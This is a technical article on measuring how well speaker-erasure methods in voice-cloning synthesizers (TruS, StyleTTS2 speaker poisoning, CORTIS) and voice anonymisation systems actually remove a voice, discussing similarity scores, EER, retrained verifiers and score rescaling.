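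S = (X − P) / ‖X − P‖

It then subtracts a multiple α of the part of X that lies along this direction:

X′ = X − α (X · S) S

Suppose the average is (4, 2) and Anna's activation is (4, 7). The difference is (0, 5), so S is (0, 1), and the part of Anna's activation along S is 7. With α = 1, the result is (4, 0). Lee and colleagues use α = 1.2, which gives (4, −1.4). In this example, TruS moves the second number past the average of 2, so it doesn't replace Anna's activation with the average one.

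TruS edits only the layers where the speaker to be forgotten differs most from the average, as measured by cosine similarity, and within those layers only the steps with below-average similarity. The cut-off for layers is one standard deviation above the mean, which would include about 84% of them if the values followed a bell curve. Selecting layers made little difference to the similarity score, which was 0.477 for speakers from the training data with the chosen cut-off and 0.462 when every layer was edited. Editing every layer also raised word errors from 3.25% to 3.71%.

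Output for retained speakers should be unchanged, provided the system correctly identifies the speaker in the prompt. Lee and colleagues report the original model's scores for retained speakers, but not how often TruS would misclassify one as a forget speaker.

A filter can very often mistake retained speakers for a forget speaker. Lertpetchpun and colleagues tried a simple filter on StyleTTS2 that replaced any prompt whose similarity to any recording of a forget speaker was above 0.86. With one forget speaker, the filter lowered the similarity between retained speakers and their clones from 0.87 to 0.63, the level for two different people, so it must have replaced nearly all of the retained speakers' prompts.

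### Does 0.477 count as another person?

The table gives the results for ten forget speakers from F5-TTS's training data, with retained speakers from LibriSpeech. Word errors are in per cent.

| Model | Forget, similarity | Forget, word errors | Retained, similarity | Retained, word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS, no erasure | 0.657 | 3.36 | 0.678 | 1.95 |
| Sample-guided | 0.106 | 3.70 | 0.290 | 2.12 |
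| Teacher-guided | 0.510 | 4.03 | 0.549 | 2.21 |
| TruS | 0.477 | 3.25 | 0.678 | 1.95 |

The meaning of the 0.477 score depends on the encoder that produced it. Lee and colleagues cite ECAPA-TDNN, but they may have used a combination of ECAPA-TDNN and WavLM. *F5-TTS* (2024), the paper that introduced the synthesizer, measures similarity with an encoder based on WavLM Large. The synthesizer's evaluation code feeds WavLM's output into an ECAPA-TDNN network, which is in the file ecapa_tdnn.py in a copy posted by the user dungby4 as *F5-tts*. *F5-TTS* also reports a score of 0.66 for ordinary clones on LibriSpeech, close to the 0.668 and 0.678 that Lee and colleagues found. The combined encoder therefore seems more likely, though similar averages don't prove that they used it.

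Either way, 0.477 is too high for an unrelated voice. On the WavLM encoder that Kim and colleagues used, strangers averaged 0.09. If the same floor applies here, the share of the original clones' resemblance that remains is

(0.477 − 0.09) / (0.657 − 0.09) = 68%

The share is 61% if the floor is 0.19, the value Kunešová and colleagues found for plain ECAPA-TDNN. The sample-guided model is a more direct comparison because Lee and colleagues tested it on the same forget speakers. Its output scored 0.106 with only 3.70% of the words wrong, so intelligible F5-TTS speech can score far below 0.477 with this encoder.

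Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), three of whom had also worked on the VoiceBox study, give a wider calibration in *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*. They scored 200 pairs of real LibriSpeech recordings with a WavLM encoder. With extreme values left out, same-speaker pairs ranged from 0.46 to 0.90 and different-speaker pairs from −0.05 to 0.32. They count an erasure as failed if the forget speaker's average is above 0.32, and cloning of retained speakers as failed if their average is below 0.46. By these limits, TruS's score of 0.477 fails as erasure and would pass as successful cloning.

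Some synthesizers get a score like this even when they are used to copy a voice. *F5-TTS* reports that a cloning system called FireRedTTS scored 0.47 on LibriSpeech with no erasure. On another English test it scored 0.46, and listeners rated its similarity at 2.94, compared with 3.91 for genuine recordings and 3.89 for the F5-TTS system. They clearly heard a weaker copy, though FireRedTTS also sounded less natural, which may have lowered the ratings. Listeners might hear a similar partial likeness in TruS's output, but Lee and colleagues ran no listening test.

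An average of 0.477 could also come from scores that vary widely between outputs. If a third of the outputs had fallen to 0.106 and the rest had stayed at 0.657, the average would be about the same. TruS would then have erased the voice completely in some outputs and not at all in others. A histogram of the scores would show whether this happened.

### What caused the drop of 0.18?

Word errors did not rise for the seen speakers (those in the training data), so TruS probably didn't damage their speech much. For the ten LibriSpeech speakers, who were unseen, similarity fell by the same amount, but word errors rose to 3.26%.

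There is fairly good evidence that TruS can lower similarity without the extra word errors. When Lee and colleagues averaged 50 retained speakers instead of 30, similarity for the unseen speakers was about the same, at 0.484, but the word error rate was only 2.35%.

For the seen speakers, averaging over 50 retained speakers worked less well than averaging over 30. Similarity was 0.535 with 10 retained speakers, 0.477 with 30 and 0.525 with 50. The drop in similarity was 0.180 with 30 and 0.132 with 50. Lee and colleagues chose 30 partly because it did best on these same ten people, so the 0.180 figure probably overstates how well the method works.

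Lee and colleagues report no measure of sound quality, so a change in tone or background noise that left the words clear could account for some of the 0.18. The CREMA-D clones had scored far lower with no erasure.

A useful control would be to change Anna's activations by the same amount in random directions. If her similarity also fell by 0.18, the cause would be disturbing the network rather than removing anything specific to her. A smaller fall would support the claim that TruS finds directions related to identity.

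### Replacing a style in StyleTTS2

StyleTTS2 represents a voice and manner of speaking with a style vector. A network called the style encoder extracts this vector from a recording. A second network, the diffusion module, starts from noise and generates a style vector for the new sentence, guided by a reference recording. Lertpetchpun and colleagues retrained only the diffusion module. They call the method speaker poisoning, by analogy with attacks that train a model to fail on particular inputs.

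During training, the experimenters choose a retained speaker, say Beth, and give the module a recording of her as the reference. Half of the time they replace this recording with one of Anna, the forget speaker, but still train the module to produce Beth's style:

loss = ‖z − t‖²

Here z is the module's output and t is the target, Beth's style vector. In teacher-guided training, adapted from the VoiceBox method, the original diffusion module generates t. In encoder-guided training, the style encoder extracts t from Beth's real recording. Lertpetchpun and colleagues expected the extracted vector to be a cleaner target because it doesn't include the original module's errors.

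They also tried adding a triplet loss, which compares the output with a forget speaker's style vector, n, as well as with the target:

triplet loss = max(0, ‖z − t‖² − ‖z − n‖² + 0.3)

This loss reaches zero only when the output's squared distance to Anna is at least 0.3 greater than its squared distance to Beth. Unlike the KL loss in the VoiceBox study, it therefore has a stopping point, but it can still push the output too far. Suppose the styles lie on a single scale, with Anna at 0 and Beth at 0.2. Without the triplet loss, the best output is Beth's own 0.2. With both losses, the total is

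2(z − 0.2)² − z² + 0.3

as long as the triplet loss is above zero. This total is lowest at z = 0.4, twice as far from Anna as Beth is. There may be no real voice at 0.4.

The overshoot disappears when the target is far enough from Anna and the module can reproduce it exactly. How often the overshoot matters depends on the distances between real style vectors, which Lertpetchpun and colleagues don't report.

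### A score below a stranger's

The table shows the most informative comparison, which is between the retrained models and the prompt-swapping test for one seen speaker. In the prompt-swapping test, the output really was in a different voice. Naturalness is an automatic estimate from 1 to 5.

| Output for the forget speaker | Similarity | Word errors | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.88 | 2.72 | 4.27 |
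| Original model, another person's prompt | 0.63 | 2.57 | 4.29 |
| Teacher-guided | 0.77 | 2.62 | 4.34 |
| Teacher-guided with triplet loss | 0.74 | 2.85 | 4.36 |
| Encoder-guided | 0.77 | 3.00 | 4.29 |
| Encoder-guided with triplet loss | 0.48 | 7.86 | 3.38 |

Encoder-guided training without the triplet loss kept the speech clean but closed less than half of the gap between the original clone's similarity score and the wrong person's. Adding the triplet loss lowered the score to 0.15 below the wrong person's, but it also almost tripled the word errors and reduced naturalness by nearly a point.

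The damage probably explains at least part of this low score. Lertpetchpun and colleagues suspect that the style vector leaves the natural range, which is consistent with the overshoot in the example.

But the score of 0.63 for a wrong person's voice is an average over randomly chosen people, some of whom must score lower. Suppose the forget speaker is a woman, clones of other women score 0.75 against her, and clones of men score 0.51. Random replacements would average 0.63 if half were men, but a model that always produced a man's voice would score 0.51 even if its speech were perfectly clean. The triplet loss might favour such distant voices because it penalises closeness to the forget speaker.

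Sorting the outputs by sound quality would help decide between these explanations. If the clips with clear words and normal naturalness average about 0.63, the damaged clips are pulling the average down. If the clean clips also average about 0.48, the model is producing unusually distant voices. Scoring clones of each retained speaker against the forget speaker would show whether any ordinary voice gets as low as 0.48. Another test would degrade the wrong-person clones until they had the same word errors and naturalness as the triplet model's output. If that lowered their score to 0.48, the damage alone could explain the triplet model's score.

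The results for larger groups and unseen speakers provide some further evidence. All scores in the last three columns come from encoder-guided training with the triplet loss.

| Forget speakers | Wrong person, similarity | Triplet, similarity | Word errors | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 seen | 0.63 | 0.48 | 7.86 | 3.38 |
| 1 unseen | 0.61 | 0.44 | 9.15 | 2.29 |
| 15 seen | 0.63 | 0.71 | 3.94 | 4.01 |
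| 15 unseen | 0.68 | 0.65 | 18.17 | 3.29 |
| 100 seen | 0.64 | 0.72 | 5.25 | 3.74 |

The three scores below the wrong person's level all came with naturalness under 3.4, which supports the damage explanation. However, the outputs for one seen speaker scored 0.15 below that level and those for 15 unseen speakers only 0.03 below, although their naturalness was similar. So the amount of damage, as estimated by naturalness, can't be the whole explanation. The kind of damage may matter, or the one-speaker model may also have moved to a more distant voice.

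A less dramatic result is better evidence of erasure. For the one unseen speaker, teacher-guided training with the triplet loss gave a similarity score of 0.60, almost the same as the 0.61 for a wrong person. Only 3.06% of the words were wrong, and naturalness was 4.16. A clean change of voice should produce scores like these on this encoder, although this result covers only one person. For retained speakers, similarity fell from 0.87 to 0.84. Lertpetchpun and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one speaker encoder and no listeners, so we still don't know whether people would hear somebody else.

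### AUC and forget-set similarity

Because average scores depend so much on the encoder, Lertpetchpun and colleagues also measure how well the scores separate retained speakers from forget speakers. Their measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen retained speaker's clone scores higher against its prompt than a randomly chosen output for a forget speaker:

AUC = P(retained score > forget score)

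If two retained clones score 0.90 and 0.80 and two forget outputs score 0.85 and 0.50, the retained clone scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores don't separate the groups, and 1 means they separate them completely.

AUC doesn't distinguish a changed voice from damaged speech. For one seen speaker, switching to a different person gave an AUC of 0.90, while the triplet model's damaged output gave 0.95. For one unseen speaker, the figures were 0.93 and 0.99. An AUC higher than the one from switching to a different person should therefore prompt a check for damage.

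The seen-speaker figures also hint that the damage was uneven. If the scores follow bell curves,

AUC = Φ(gap / √(σᵣ² + σ_f²))

where σᵣ and σ_f are the standard deviations for retained and forget speakers. The gap between the averages is 0.24 for the wrong-person prompts and 0.39 for the triplet model, which makes the square root about 0.19 and 0.24. The retained speakers had the same average in both cases. If their spread was also the same, the triplet model's scores for the forget speaker were more spread out, as they would be if some clips were intact and others badly broken.

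Lertpetchpun and colleagues use AUC to argue that unseen speakers are easier to suppress than seen ones. Their comparison of the best models, 0.99 against 0.95, is weak evidence because the model with the higher value also produced the worse speech. The teacher-guided models without the triplet loss provide better evidence. Their AUC was 0.90 for the unseen speaker and 0.71 for the seen one, and the speech sounded natural for both. That still compares only two people, but the 15-speaker groups show the same pattern, with 0.76 against 0.66.

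Forget-set similarity (FSSIM) measures how closely a model's outputs resemble other speakers who were meant to be forgotten. If Anna and Beth have both asked to be forgotten, a model that turns Anna's voice into Beth's hasn't protected Beth. FSSIM compares each output with the average embedding of each forget speaker except the one in the prompt. For each output, Avg-FSSIM takes the mean of these scores and Max-FSSIM takes the highest. Both are then averaged over all outputs.

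With 15 seen speakers, Max-FSSIM was 0.91 for every model. It was also 0.91 when Lertpetchpun and colleagues swapped in a retained speaker's prompt, which should produce an unrelated voice. Almost any voice seems to have a close match among 14 others on this encoder, so 0.91 is probably the floor and not a sign of leakage. They conclude, however, that identities still leak in the worst case, because 0.91 is above the usual threshold of 0.86.

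Averaging the embeddings raises the scores too. If the toy encoder maps two recordings of Anna to (3, 4, 3) and (3, 4, −3), their similarity is 16/34, or 0.47. Each scores 0.86 against their average, (3, 4, 0), because averaging cancels the difference between them. A threshold set for pairs of single recordings therefore doesn't apply to comparisons with an average.

Only encoder-guided training with the triplet loss gave Max-FSSIM values clearly below the wrong-person floor. With 15 unseen speakers, the value was 0.81 instead of 0.91, but more than 18% of the words were wrong. Damage to the speech can improve this score, as it can with AUC.

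*Targeted Speaker Poisoning Framework in Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (Trachu, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the paper, claimed in its abstract to give strong privacy for up to 15 speakers. The later version limits the claim to comparisons with the prompt. Even that claim seems too strong for the seen speakers. Encoder-guided training without the triplet loss left their similarity score at 0.74. A wrong person scored 0.63 and the original clones scored 0.88, so about 44% of the resemblance remained. With 100 speakers, the same method left a score of 0.81, or about 71% of the resemblance.

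### Erasing speakers one after another

All these tests erase a fixed group of voices at once, but people would ask to be forgotten at different times. Kim, Kang and colleagues tested successive requests on VoiceBox. At each request they used only the current person's recordings, because keeping recordings of people who had asked earlier would conflict with their requests for deletion.

The table shows similarity after successive requests. CORTIS is the method that Kim, Kang and colleagues propose.

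| Model | First speaker | Second speaker | Third speaker | Retained speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.721 | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.649 |
| Teacher-guided, first request | 0.164 | | | 0.624 |
| Teacher-guided, second request | 0.612 | 0.198 | | 0.563 |
| Teacher-guided, third request | 0.603 | 0.546 | 0.180 | 0.582 |
| CORTIS, third request | 0.172 | 0.148 | 0.124 | 0.557 |

With teacher-guided unlearning, erasing the second speaker brought back most of the first speaker's voice. Each new round of training preserves the model's general ability to clone voices, which includes cloning the first speaker unless something prevents it. A low similarity score right after erasure therefore doesn't show that the erasure will last. TruS avoids this problem because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

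CORTIS limits each update in two ways. First, it looks for weights that matter for forgetting the current speaker but matter little for retained speakers and earlier forget speakers. It measures this with Fisher information, which is based on how strongly small changes to a weight affect the loss, and it trains only the 30% of weights with the highest ratio. Second, it removes from each update any movement along the main directions of earlier updates:

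new update = δ − UUᵀδ

The columns of U are those earlier directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. If an earlier erasure moved the weights along (1, 0) and the new update is (3, 4), CORTIS applies only (0, 4). When Kim, Kang and colleagues left out this second step, the first two speakers' scores were back at 0.334 and 0.397 after the third request.

They controlled for more than Lee and colleagues did. Besides calibrating the encoder on real pairs, they generated every test sentence with three random seeds, checked that the forget speakers' voices were not similar to each other, and reported word errors and similarity for retained speakers. After five requests, all five forget speakers had similarity scores below 0.18, and 2.3% of their words were wrong. Average similarity for retained speakers had fallen from 0.649 to 0.527, which counts as success only because the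 limit of 0.46 is lenient. That limit is near the bottom of the range for single pairs of genuine recordings, where an average would rarely fall.

The fifth speaker's score was 0.033, below the average of 0.09 for strangers. The low word error rate makes severe damage unlikely, and 0.033 is well inside the range for pairs of real strangers. So a below-average score can come from an ordinary voice, and it becomes suspicious when the speech also gets worse or the score falls outside that range.

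The study doesn't measure naturalness, use a second encoder or include a listening test. Its demo page, *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference* (2026), has audio samples of the forget speakers after each request, so people can at least listen for a voice that comes back.

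## Voice anonymisation tested by verifiers trained on the altered speech

Voice anonymisation alters a recording so that nobody can identify the speaker, but leaves the words usable. A call centre, for example, might anonymise its calls before sending them to an outside company for analysis. Researchers in this field encountered the problem with similarity scores several years before those studying voice erasure did. A standard verifier often fails to match altered speech to the right person, partly because the alteration has hidden the voice and partly because the verifier wasn't trained on such audio. The anonymisation researchers solved this problem by training the verifier on altered speech.

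### Four test conditions

The VoicePrivacy Challenges, a series of competitions that began in 2020, compare anonymisation systems on the same recordings. *The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2024) set the rules for the third round. Each system had to output speech in the voice of a "pseudo-speaker", who need not be a real person, without distorting the words or the emotion. A verifier then compared the altered recordings with reference recordings of known people.

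A higher EER means better anonymisation here, and at 50% the verifier can't link recordings to people. The goal for erasure in the first section was 0%, because that EER came from comparing a synthesizer's output with genuine recordings of one person.

The EER also depends on the information available to the verifier. *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (Tomashenko, Wang and colleagues, 2021) defined four conditions.

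| Condition | Reference recordings | Recordings to identify | Verifier's training speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | Original | Original | Original |
| Ignorant | Original | Altered | Original |
| Lazy-informed | Altered | Altered | Original |
| Semi-informed | Altered | Altered | Altered |

In the last two conditions, the references get different pseudo-speakers from the recordings to identify. Otherwise the verifier could simply match the new voices.

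A typical erasure test resembles the ignorant condition because it compares synthetic speech with a real recording, using an encoder trained on natural speech. *Anonymizing Speech* argues instead for the semi-informed condition, in which the verifier is retrained on altered speech. The retrained verifier learns to partly undo the alteration, so a high EER is more likely to come from good anonymisation than from an unsuitable verifier. The 2024 round used only the semi-informed condition, but Tomashenko and colleagues warned that a badly trained verifier still gives a false sense of privacy.

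### Shifting everyone's resonances

One of the challenge's own example systems, B2, shows why retraining matters. It uses no neural network. It represents each resonance of the voice as an angle between 0 and π, where π stands for 8,000 Hz, and changes the angle by

new angle = (old angle)^α

With α = 0.8, the value used in the 2020 version, a resonance at 500 Hz moves to about 690 Hz and one at 550 Hz moves to about 750 Hz. If the first is Anna's and the second is Beth's, both women now sound unlike their original recordings but still differ from each other, so a verifier trained on shifted speech can tell them apart.

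The 2020 version of B2 raised the average EER from 3.29% to at least 22% in the ignorant condition. From the 2022 round onwards, the organisers chose α at random, which should make the shift harder to undo. In 2024, each recording got its own value between 0.5 and 0.9. Even so, a retrained verifier had an EER of 4.52% on the altered speech, compared with 4.59% on the original recordings, so B2 did not hide the speakers from it. B2 did make the words much harder to recognise, raising word errors from 1.85% to 9.95%.

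### How much of the privacy was mismatch?

The 2020 results include a more dramatic case. A system called K2 had an EER above 50% in the ignorant condition, which looks like perfect anonymisation. In the lazy-informed condition, its EER was 3.75%, barely above the 3.29% for unprotected speech. If 50% counts as complete privacy, the share that disappeared is

(50 − 3.75) / (50 − 3.29) = 99%

The verifier was the same in both conditions. The only change was that the reference recordings had also gone through K2.

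Unfamiliar audio shouldn't be treated as the whole explanation for the 99%, though. Tomashenko and colleagues point out that K2's output was acoustically very different from the originals, but it was also in a different voice. Their 47 listeners rated altered speech from all nine systems in the listening test, including K2, as much less similar to the original speaker than that speaker's own recordings. Altering the references removes both differences. The organisers attribute K2's failure to its choice of new voices. It took them from the small set of test speakers instead of a large outside collection, and few speakers were confused with each other.

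Another entry does more to isolate the effect of processing. The main example system, B1, extracts a speaker vector from the recording, replaces it with an average of other people's vectors, and synthesises the speech again. One team ran essentially the same system but kept the original vector, so it made no deliberate change to the voice. In the ignorant condition, the EER was still at least 22.56%. B1 itself was above 50%. Resynthesis alone therefore accounts for at least

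(22.56 − 3.29) / (50 − 3.29) = 41%

of B1's apparent privacy. This is a rough figure, since EERs don't add up neatly. Some of the voice may also have been lost in resynthesis, as happens with coarse codecs, so the 41% isn't purely a mismatch either. Still, an encoder that had only ever seen natural speech would have credited this system with a good deal of anonymisation that nobody had attempted.

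An EER above 50% means that altered recordings tended to score lower against their own speaker than against other people. B1's design probably causes this, because it averages 100 vectors drawn at random from the 200 least like the speaker's. A voice that is reliably unlike Anna's is a clue to her identity, since anyone who notices the pattern can reverse the verifier's answers. The same could happen with an erasure method that pushes its output away from the forget speaker, as the triplet loss did in StyleTTS2.

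After the 2020 competition, the organisers retrained the verifier for six of the systems. The EER fell substantially for all six, to below the lazy-informed level and closer to the level of unprotected speech.

### Results with retrained verifiers

By 2024, the entrants knew they would face a retrained verifier. The table gives some of the results, in per cent, from the evaluation plan and *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026).

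| System | EER | Word errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 4.59 | 1.85 |
| B2, shifts the resonances | 4.52 | 9.95 |
| B1, replaces the speaker vector | 6.07 | 2.91 |
| B3, resynthesises from phonemes in an artificial voice | 27.32 | 4.35 |
| B4, generates codec tokens from a stranger's prompt | 30.26 | 5.90 |
| B5, resynthesises from coarse codes for speech sounds | 34.34 | 4.37 |
| T10-2, separates voice, words and emotion in a codec | 40.4 | 3.2 |
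| T8-5, mixes transcription with voice conversion | 41.3 | 3.2 |
| T8-1, transcribes the speech and has a synthesizer read it | 49.5 | 3.75 |

B1 scored above 50% in the ignorant condition in 2020, but 6.07% in the 2024 test. The two figures come from different versions of B1, different verifiers and partly different recordings, so the gap can't be attributed to retraining alone. But the 2024 figure is low enough by itself to show that B1 offers little protection.

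T8-1 is a useful check on the test. It turns the recording into text, and another synthesizer reads the text aloud, so only the words get through. The EER of 49.5% shows that the test can give the right answer when the voice has gone. The cost was the emotion. A recogniser with four emotions to choose from averaged 30.6% on T8-1's output, compared with 71% on the originals and 25% for guessing. (T10-2 kept the emotion much better, at 60.8%, but it broke one of the competition's rules.)

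T8-5 anonymised each recording with either T8-1 (60% probability) or a voice-conversion method (40%), selected at random. Voice-conversion systems typically had EERs of no more than 10% when used alone, so T8-5's 41.3% probably averages over well-hidden recordings and a large minority that are much easier to identify. An average over ten forget speakers could conceal one badly protected person in the same way.

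### Stronger verifiers

All these EERs came from one verifier design, an ECAPA-TDNN that the organisers' scripts trained on altered speech from 921 people. Entrants weren't allowed to change it. To find out whether a better verifier could lower these EERs, the organisers held a second competition, in which teams built verifiers instead. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*, gave the teams the output of seven anonymisation systems, including B3, B4, B5, T10-2 and T8-5.

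The best verifiers lowered the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points, depending on the anonymisation system, a relative drop of 25% to 44%. Tomashenko and colleagues conclude that the 2024 results had overestimated the privacy of the best systems, though these still gave moderate protection.

The later paper on the third challenge gives inconsistent EERs for the four systems that had started above 40%. After the new attacks, they are 20% or more in one passage and below 20% in another. The first figure must be right if the ranges above are correct, because a system that starts at 40.4% and loses at most 18 points can't end below about 22%.

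For six of the seven systems, the most successful verifier was an existing one adapted to the altered speech. Such a verifier already captures much of how voices differ, so it has to learn only what the alteration does to them. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Voice Anonymization Systems with Augmented Feature and Speaker Identity Difference*, identified the difference between original and altered speech as the main obstacle and used more varied training data to reduce it.

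One team trained its verifier only on text. The organisers marked the entry as breaking the rules because it used an undeclared language model, but the idea still matters to testers. A verifier could use word choice to tell apart people who read different books aloud, however much their voices were changed.

### The same test on a synthesizer

The studies of VoiceBox, F5-TTS and StyleTTS2 all scored their output with ready-made encoders, so none of them ran the equivalent of the semi-informed condition. A tester could do so by training a classifier on the altered synthesizer's output to name the forget speaker who was in the prompt:

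1. Collect prompts from each forget speaker, taken from several recording sessions.
2. Have the altered synthesizer speak the same sentences from every prompt, several times each with different random noise.
3. Take an existing speaker encoder and train it further on the output from some of the sessions, so that it names the forget speaker.
4. Measure how often it is right on output from the other sessions.

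Using the same sentences for everyone stops the classifier from relying on the words. Separate sessions matter because a synthesizer such as VoiceBox can copy the hiss and room sound of its prompt, so the classifier might otherwise learn to recognise Anna's microphone. If all of Anna's sessions used the same microphone, the tester needs new recordings of her on another one.

With ten forget speakers, random guessing is right 10% of the time. If the classifier is right 60% of the time, information about the speaker is getting through the model, however low the similarity score is. An accuracy of 20% could mean that only the speaker's sex is getting through. If five of the ten are women and the replacement voice always has the same sex as the prompt, a classifier that detects only sex will be right 20% of the time.

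An accuracy near 10% may only mean that the classifier is weak, so the tester should also train the same kind of classifier on the original synthesizer's output. If that classifier identifies nearly every speaker, but the one trained on the altered speech is at chance, the erasure has removed at least the information that this kind of classifier can use.

A verifier would be more informative than a classifier, because it would also have to work on people outside its training data. But training one takes many speakers whose voices have all been altered in the same way, and VoicePrivacy had 921. A VoiceBox model that has unlearned ten people alters only those ten voices, and unlearning hundreds more would produce a different model. TruS is easier to test because it doesn't change the model's weights. The tester could apply it to hundreds of retained speakers as if they had asked to be forgotten,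 train a verifier on the output, and test the verifier on the real forget speakers.

### Traceable without a resemblance

A classifier can identify the speaker in the prompt even if the output sounds nothing like that person. Suppose the altered synthesizer always answers Anna's prompts in one stranger's voice and Beth's in another's. A classifier trained on these outputs would soon identify the speaker correctly every time, though nobody listening would recognise either woman's voice. It could also identify Anna from a faint buzz that appears only with her prompts, or from her rhythm, which a method like TruS deliberately leaves in the output.

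The 2020 challenge measured these two properties separately. Both measures start from a table that compares every speaker with every other speaker. D is the difference between the average similarity of same-speaker pairs and that of different-speaker pairs, ignoring the sign:

de-identification = 1 − D(original, altered) / D(original, original)

gain of voice distinctiveness = 10 log₁₀ [D(altered, altered) / D(original, original)]

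The first measures loss of resemblance, and reaches 100% when altered recordings are no more similar to their own speaker than to anyone else. The second is closer to a measure of traceability. It is 0 if the altered voices are as easy to tell apart as the originals, and negative if they are harder.

Suppose similarity scores between original recordings average 0.9 for the same speaker and 0.1 for different speakers, so the difference, D, is 0.8. Between original and altered recordings, the averages are 0.14 and 0.10, so D is 0.04 and de-identification is 95%. If the averages between altered recordings are 0.7 and 0.1, D is 0.6 and the gain is −1.2. The altered voices barely resemble the original speakers, but the recordings are still easy to sort by speaker.

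K2 gave a similar result, with high de-identification and only a modest loss of distinctiveness. It failed as anonymisation, which was meant to stop anyone linking the recordings to a person. The same result might count as successful erasure, because Anna's main concern is that a stranger could speak in her voice, and a consistent voice that isn't hers doesn't allow that. Whoever runs the synthesizer supplied the prompt and already knows whose it was.

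Traceability is still worth measuring, because it can mean that the change is reversible, like the fixed pitch shift discussed for VoiceBox. Replacing Anna's voice with the same stranger's voice every time is safer, as the result needn't contain anything of hers, but the classifier's accuracy can be the same in both cases. To distinguish the two cases, the tester has to try to recover Anna's voice from the altered speech and check whether the result resembles her.

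The de-identification measure compares original with altered speech, so it has the same mismatch as the ignorant condition. The entry that resynthesised recordings with their original speaker vectors scored about as high on de-identification as systems that changed the voice by signal processing.

Training the encoder on altered speech can help here too, but the labels have to be different. If the tester labels the output from Anna's prompts "Anna", the encoder will learn to give that label to whatever voice comes out, even a stranger's, and its score will measure traceability. To measure resemblance, the tester can instead train it on genuine recordings of retained speakers together with the altered synthesizer's clones of them, leaving out the forget speakers. The encoder then learns to ignore the synthesizer's usual traces without learning to link Anna to her replacement voice.

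This adapted encoder might learn to ignore the synthesizer's small mistakes in copying a voice, which would make its similarity scores too high. It would also not learn to handle damage that occurs only with forget speakers, such as the broken speech from the KL method in the VoiceBox study, because the retained speakers' clones contain no examples of it.

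## How an erasure test can control for nuisance factors

Training an encoder on the synthesizer's own clones takes extra work, and the resulting encoder has its own weaknesses, so most erasure tests will probably keep using ready-made encoders. These can still give good evidence if the tester compares the right recordings. Suppose the tester has the original synthesizer, the altered one and several recordings of Anna, the forget speaker. The altered synthesizer's output scores lower against her recordings than the original's did, and the tester wants to know how much of the fall comes from a change of voice. It makes sense to start with the easiest checks and leave the listening test until last.

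### Matching the recordings

The tester should first make the recordings as alike as possible in everything except the voice. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend matching the text and the spectra and checking the noise levels. The tester should also start the original and altered models from the same prompts and the same random noise, so that only the erasure differs between them.

The altered model may still speak faster or stop early. The tester can trim the silences and cut every clip to the same amount of speech. If one set is noisier, adding noise to the cleaner set is safer than removing it from the other, because noise-removal software can also change the voice. A tester who uses an equaliser should also apply it to the strangers' recordings, and report scores with and without it.

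Matching controls only for factors the tester has thought of and can measure. Reference scores from real people help control for other factors, provided the recordings were made under the same conditions as the test.

### Rescaling the score

The different-speaker floor and the same-speaker ceiling put the output's score, S, on a common scale. If the synthesizer uses a vocoder or codec, the real recordings behind both figures should pass through it as well. The rescaled score is then

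rescaled score = (S − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A value of 0 means the output is no closer to Anna's voice than a stranger's is, and 1 means it is as close as a second genuine recording of her. The table rescales the VoiceBox results using the floor of 0.09 and the ceiling of 0.66 that Kim and colleagues measured.

| VoiceBox model | Forget, raw | Forget, rescaled | Retained, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
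| Original | 0.708 | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| Negative gradient | 0.402 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| KL divergence | 0.179 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Sample-guided | 0.194 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Teacher-guided | 0.169 | 0.14 | 0.95 |

A raw score of 0.402 may look low, but the negative-gradient model kept more than half of the resemblance.

The original clones of the forget speakers score above 1, perhaps because a clone, unlike a second genuine recording, shares its prompt's background. The ceiling may also be slightly wrong for these speakers, because they came from LibriHeavy and the reference pairs came from LibriSpeech.

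With 100 pairs behind each reference score, sampling error shifts the teacher-guided result by only about 0.03 either way. The choice of floor matters more. If this encoder gives about 0.17 to VoiceBox speech in an unrelated voice, as the other VoiceBox experiments suggest, the teacher-guided score falls from 0.14 to zero. A floor measured on the synthesizer's own output is therefore better than one measured on real recordings. Lertpetchpun and colleagues have such a floor from their prompt-swapping test. With it, and with the original clones as the ceiling, the lowest score for one seen speaker in StyleTTS2 becomes

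(0.48 − 0.63) / (0.88 − 0.63) = −0.60

A value this far below zero calls for the checks on damage and distant voices described earlier.

With the original clones as the ceiling, the scaled score measures how much of the model's earlier ability remains, while with real recordings as the ceiling, it measures how close the output still is to the person. The two scores differ most when the original clones were poor. For the VoiceBox model trained on LibriTTS, speaker similarity fell from 0.503 to 0.184 after erasure, which is 0.16 on the scale set by real recordings and 0.23 on the scale set by the original clones.

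If the ceiling is close to the floor, the rescaled score means very little. With a floor of 0.19 and a ceiling of 0.25, a change of 0.02 in the raw score moves the rescaled score by a third of its range. Actors' emotional recordings might give reference scores like these. In that case, the tester needs easier material or a better encoder before testing any erasure.

### Subtracting the fall in retained speakers' scores

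An erasure can also make the whole synthesizer worse at copying voices. Retained speakers reveal this, because their scores should stay the same. The excess fall is the part of the forget speakers' fall that retained speakers did not share:

excess fall = (forget before − forget after) − (retained before − retained after)

Economists call this kind of comparison difference-in-differences. The table shows this comparison for the published results. The encoders differ, so the figures are comparable only within one synthesizer.

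| Synthesizer and method | Forget speakers' fall | Retained speakers' fall | Excess fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceBox, teacher-guided | 0.539 | 0.018 | 0.521 |
| VoiceBox, sample-guided | 0.514 | 0.126 | 0.388 |
| VoiceBox, KL divergence | 0.529 | 0.241 | 0.288 |
| VoiceBox, negative gradient | 0.306 | 0.212 | 0.094 |
| F5-TTS, teacher-guided | 0.147 | 0.129 | 0.018 |
| F5-TTS, sample-guided | 0.551 | 0.388 | 0.163 |
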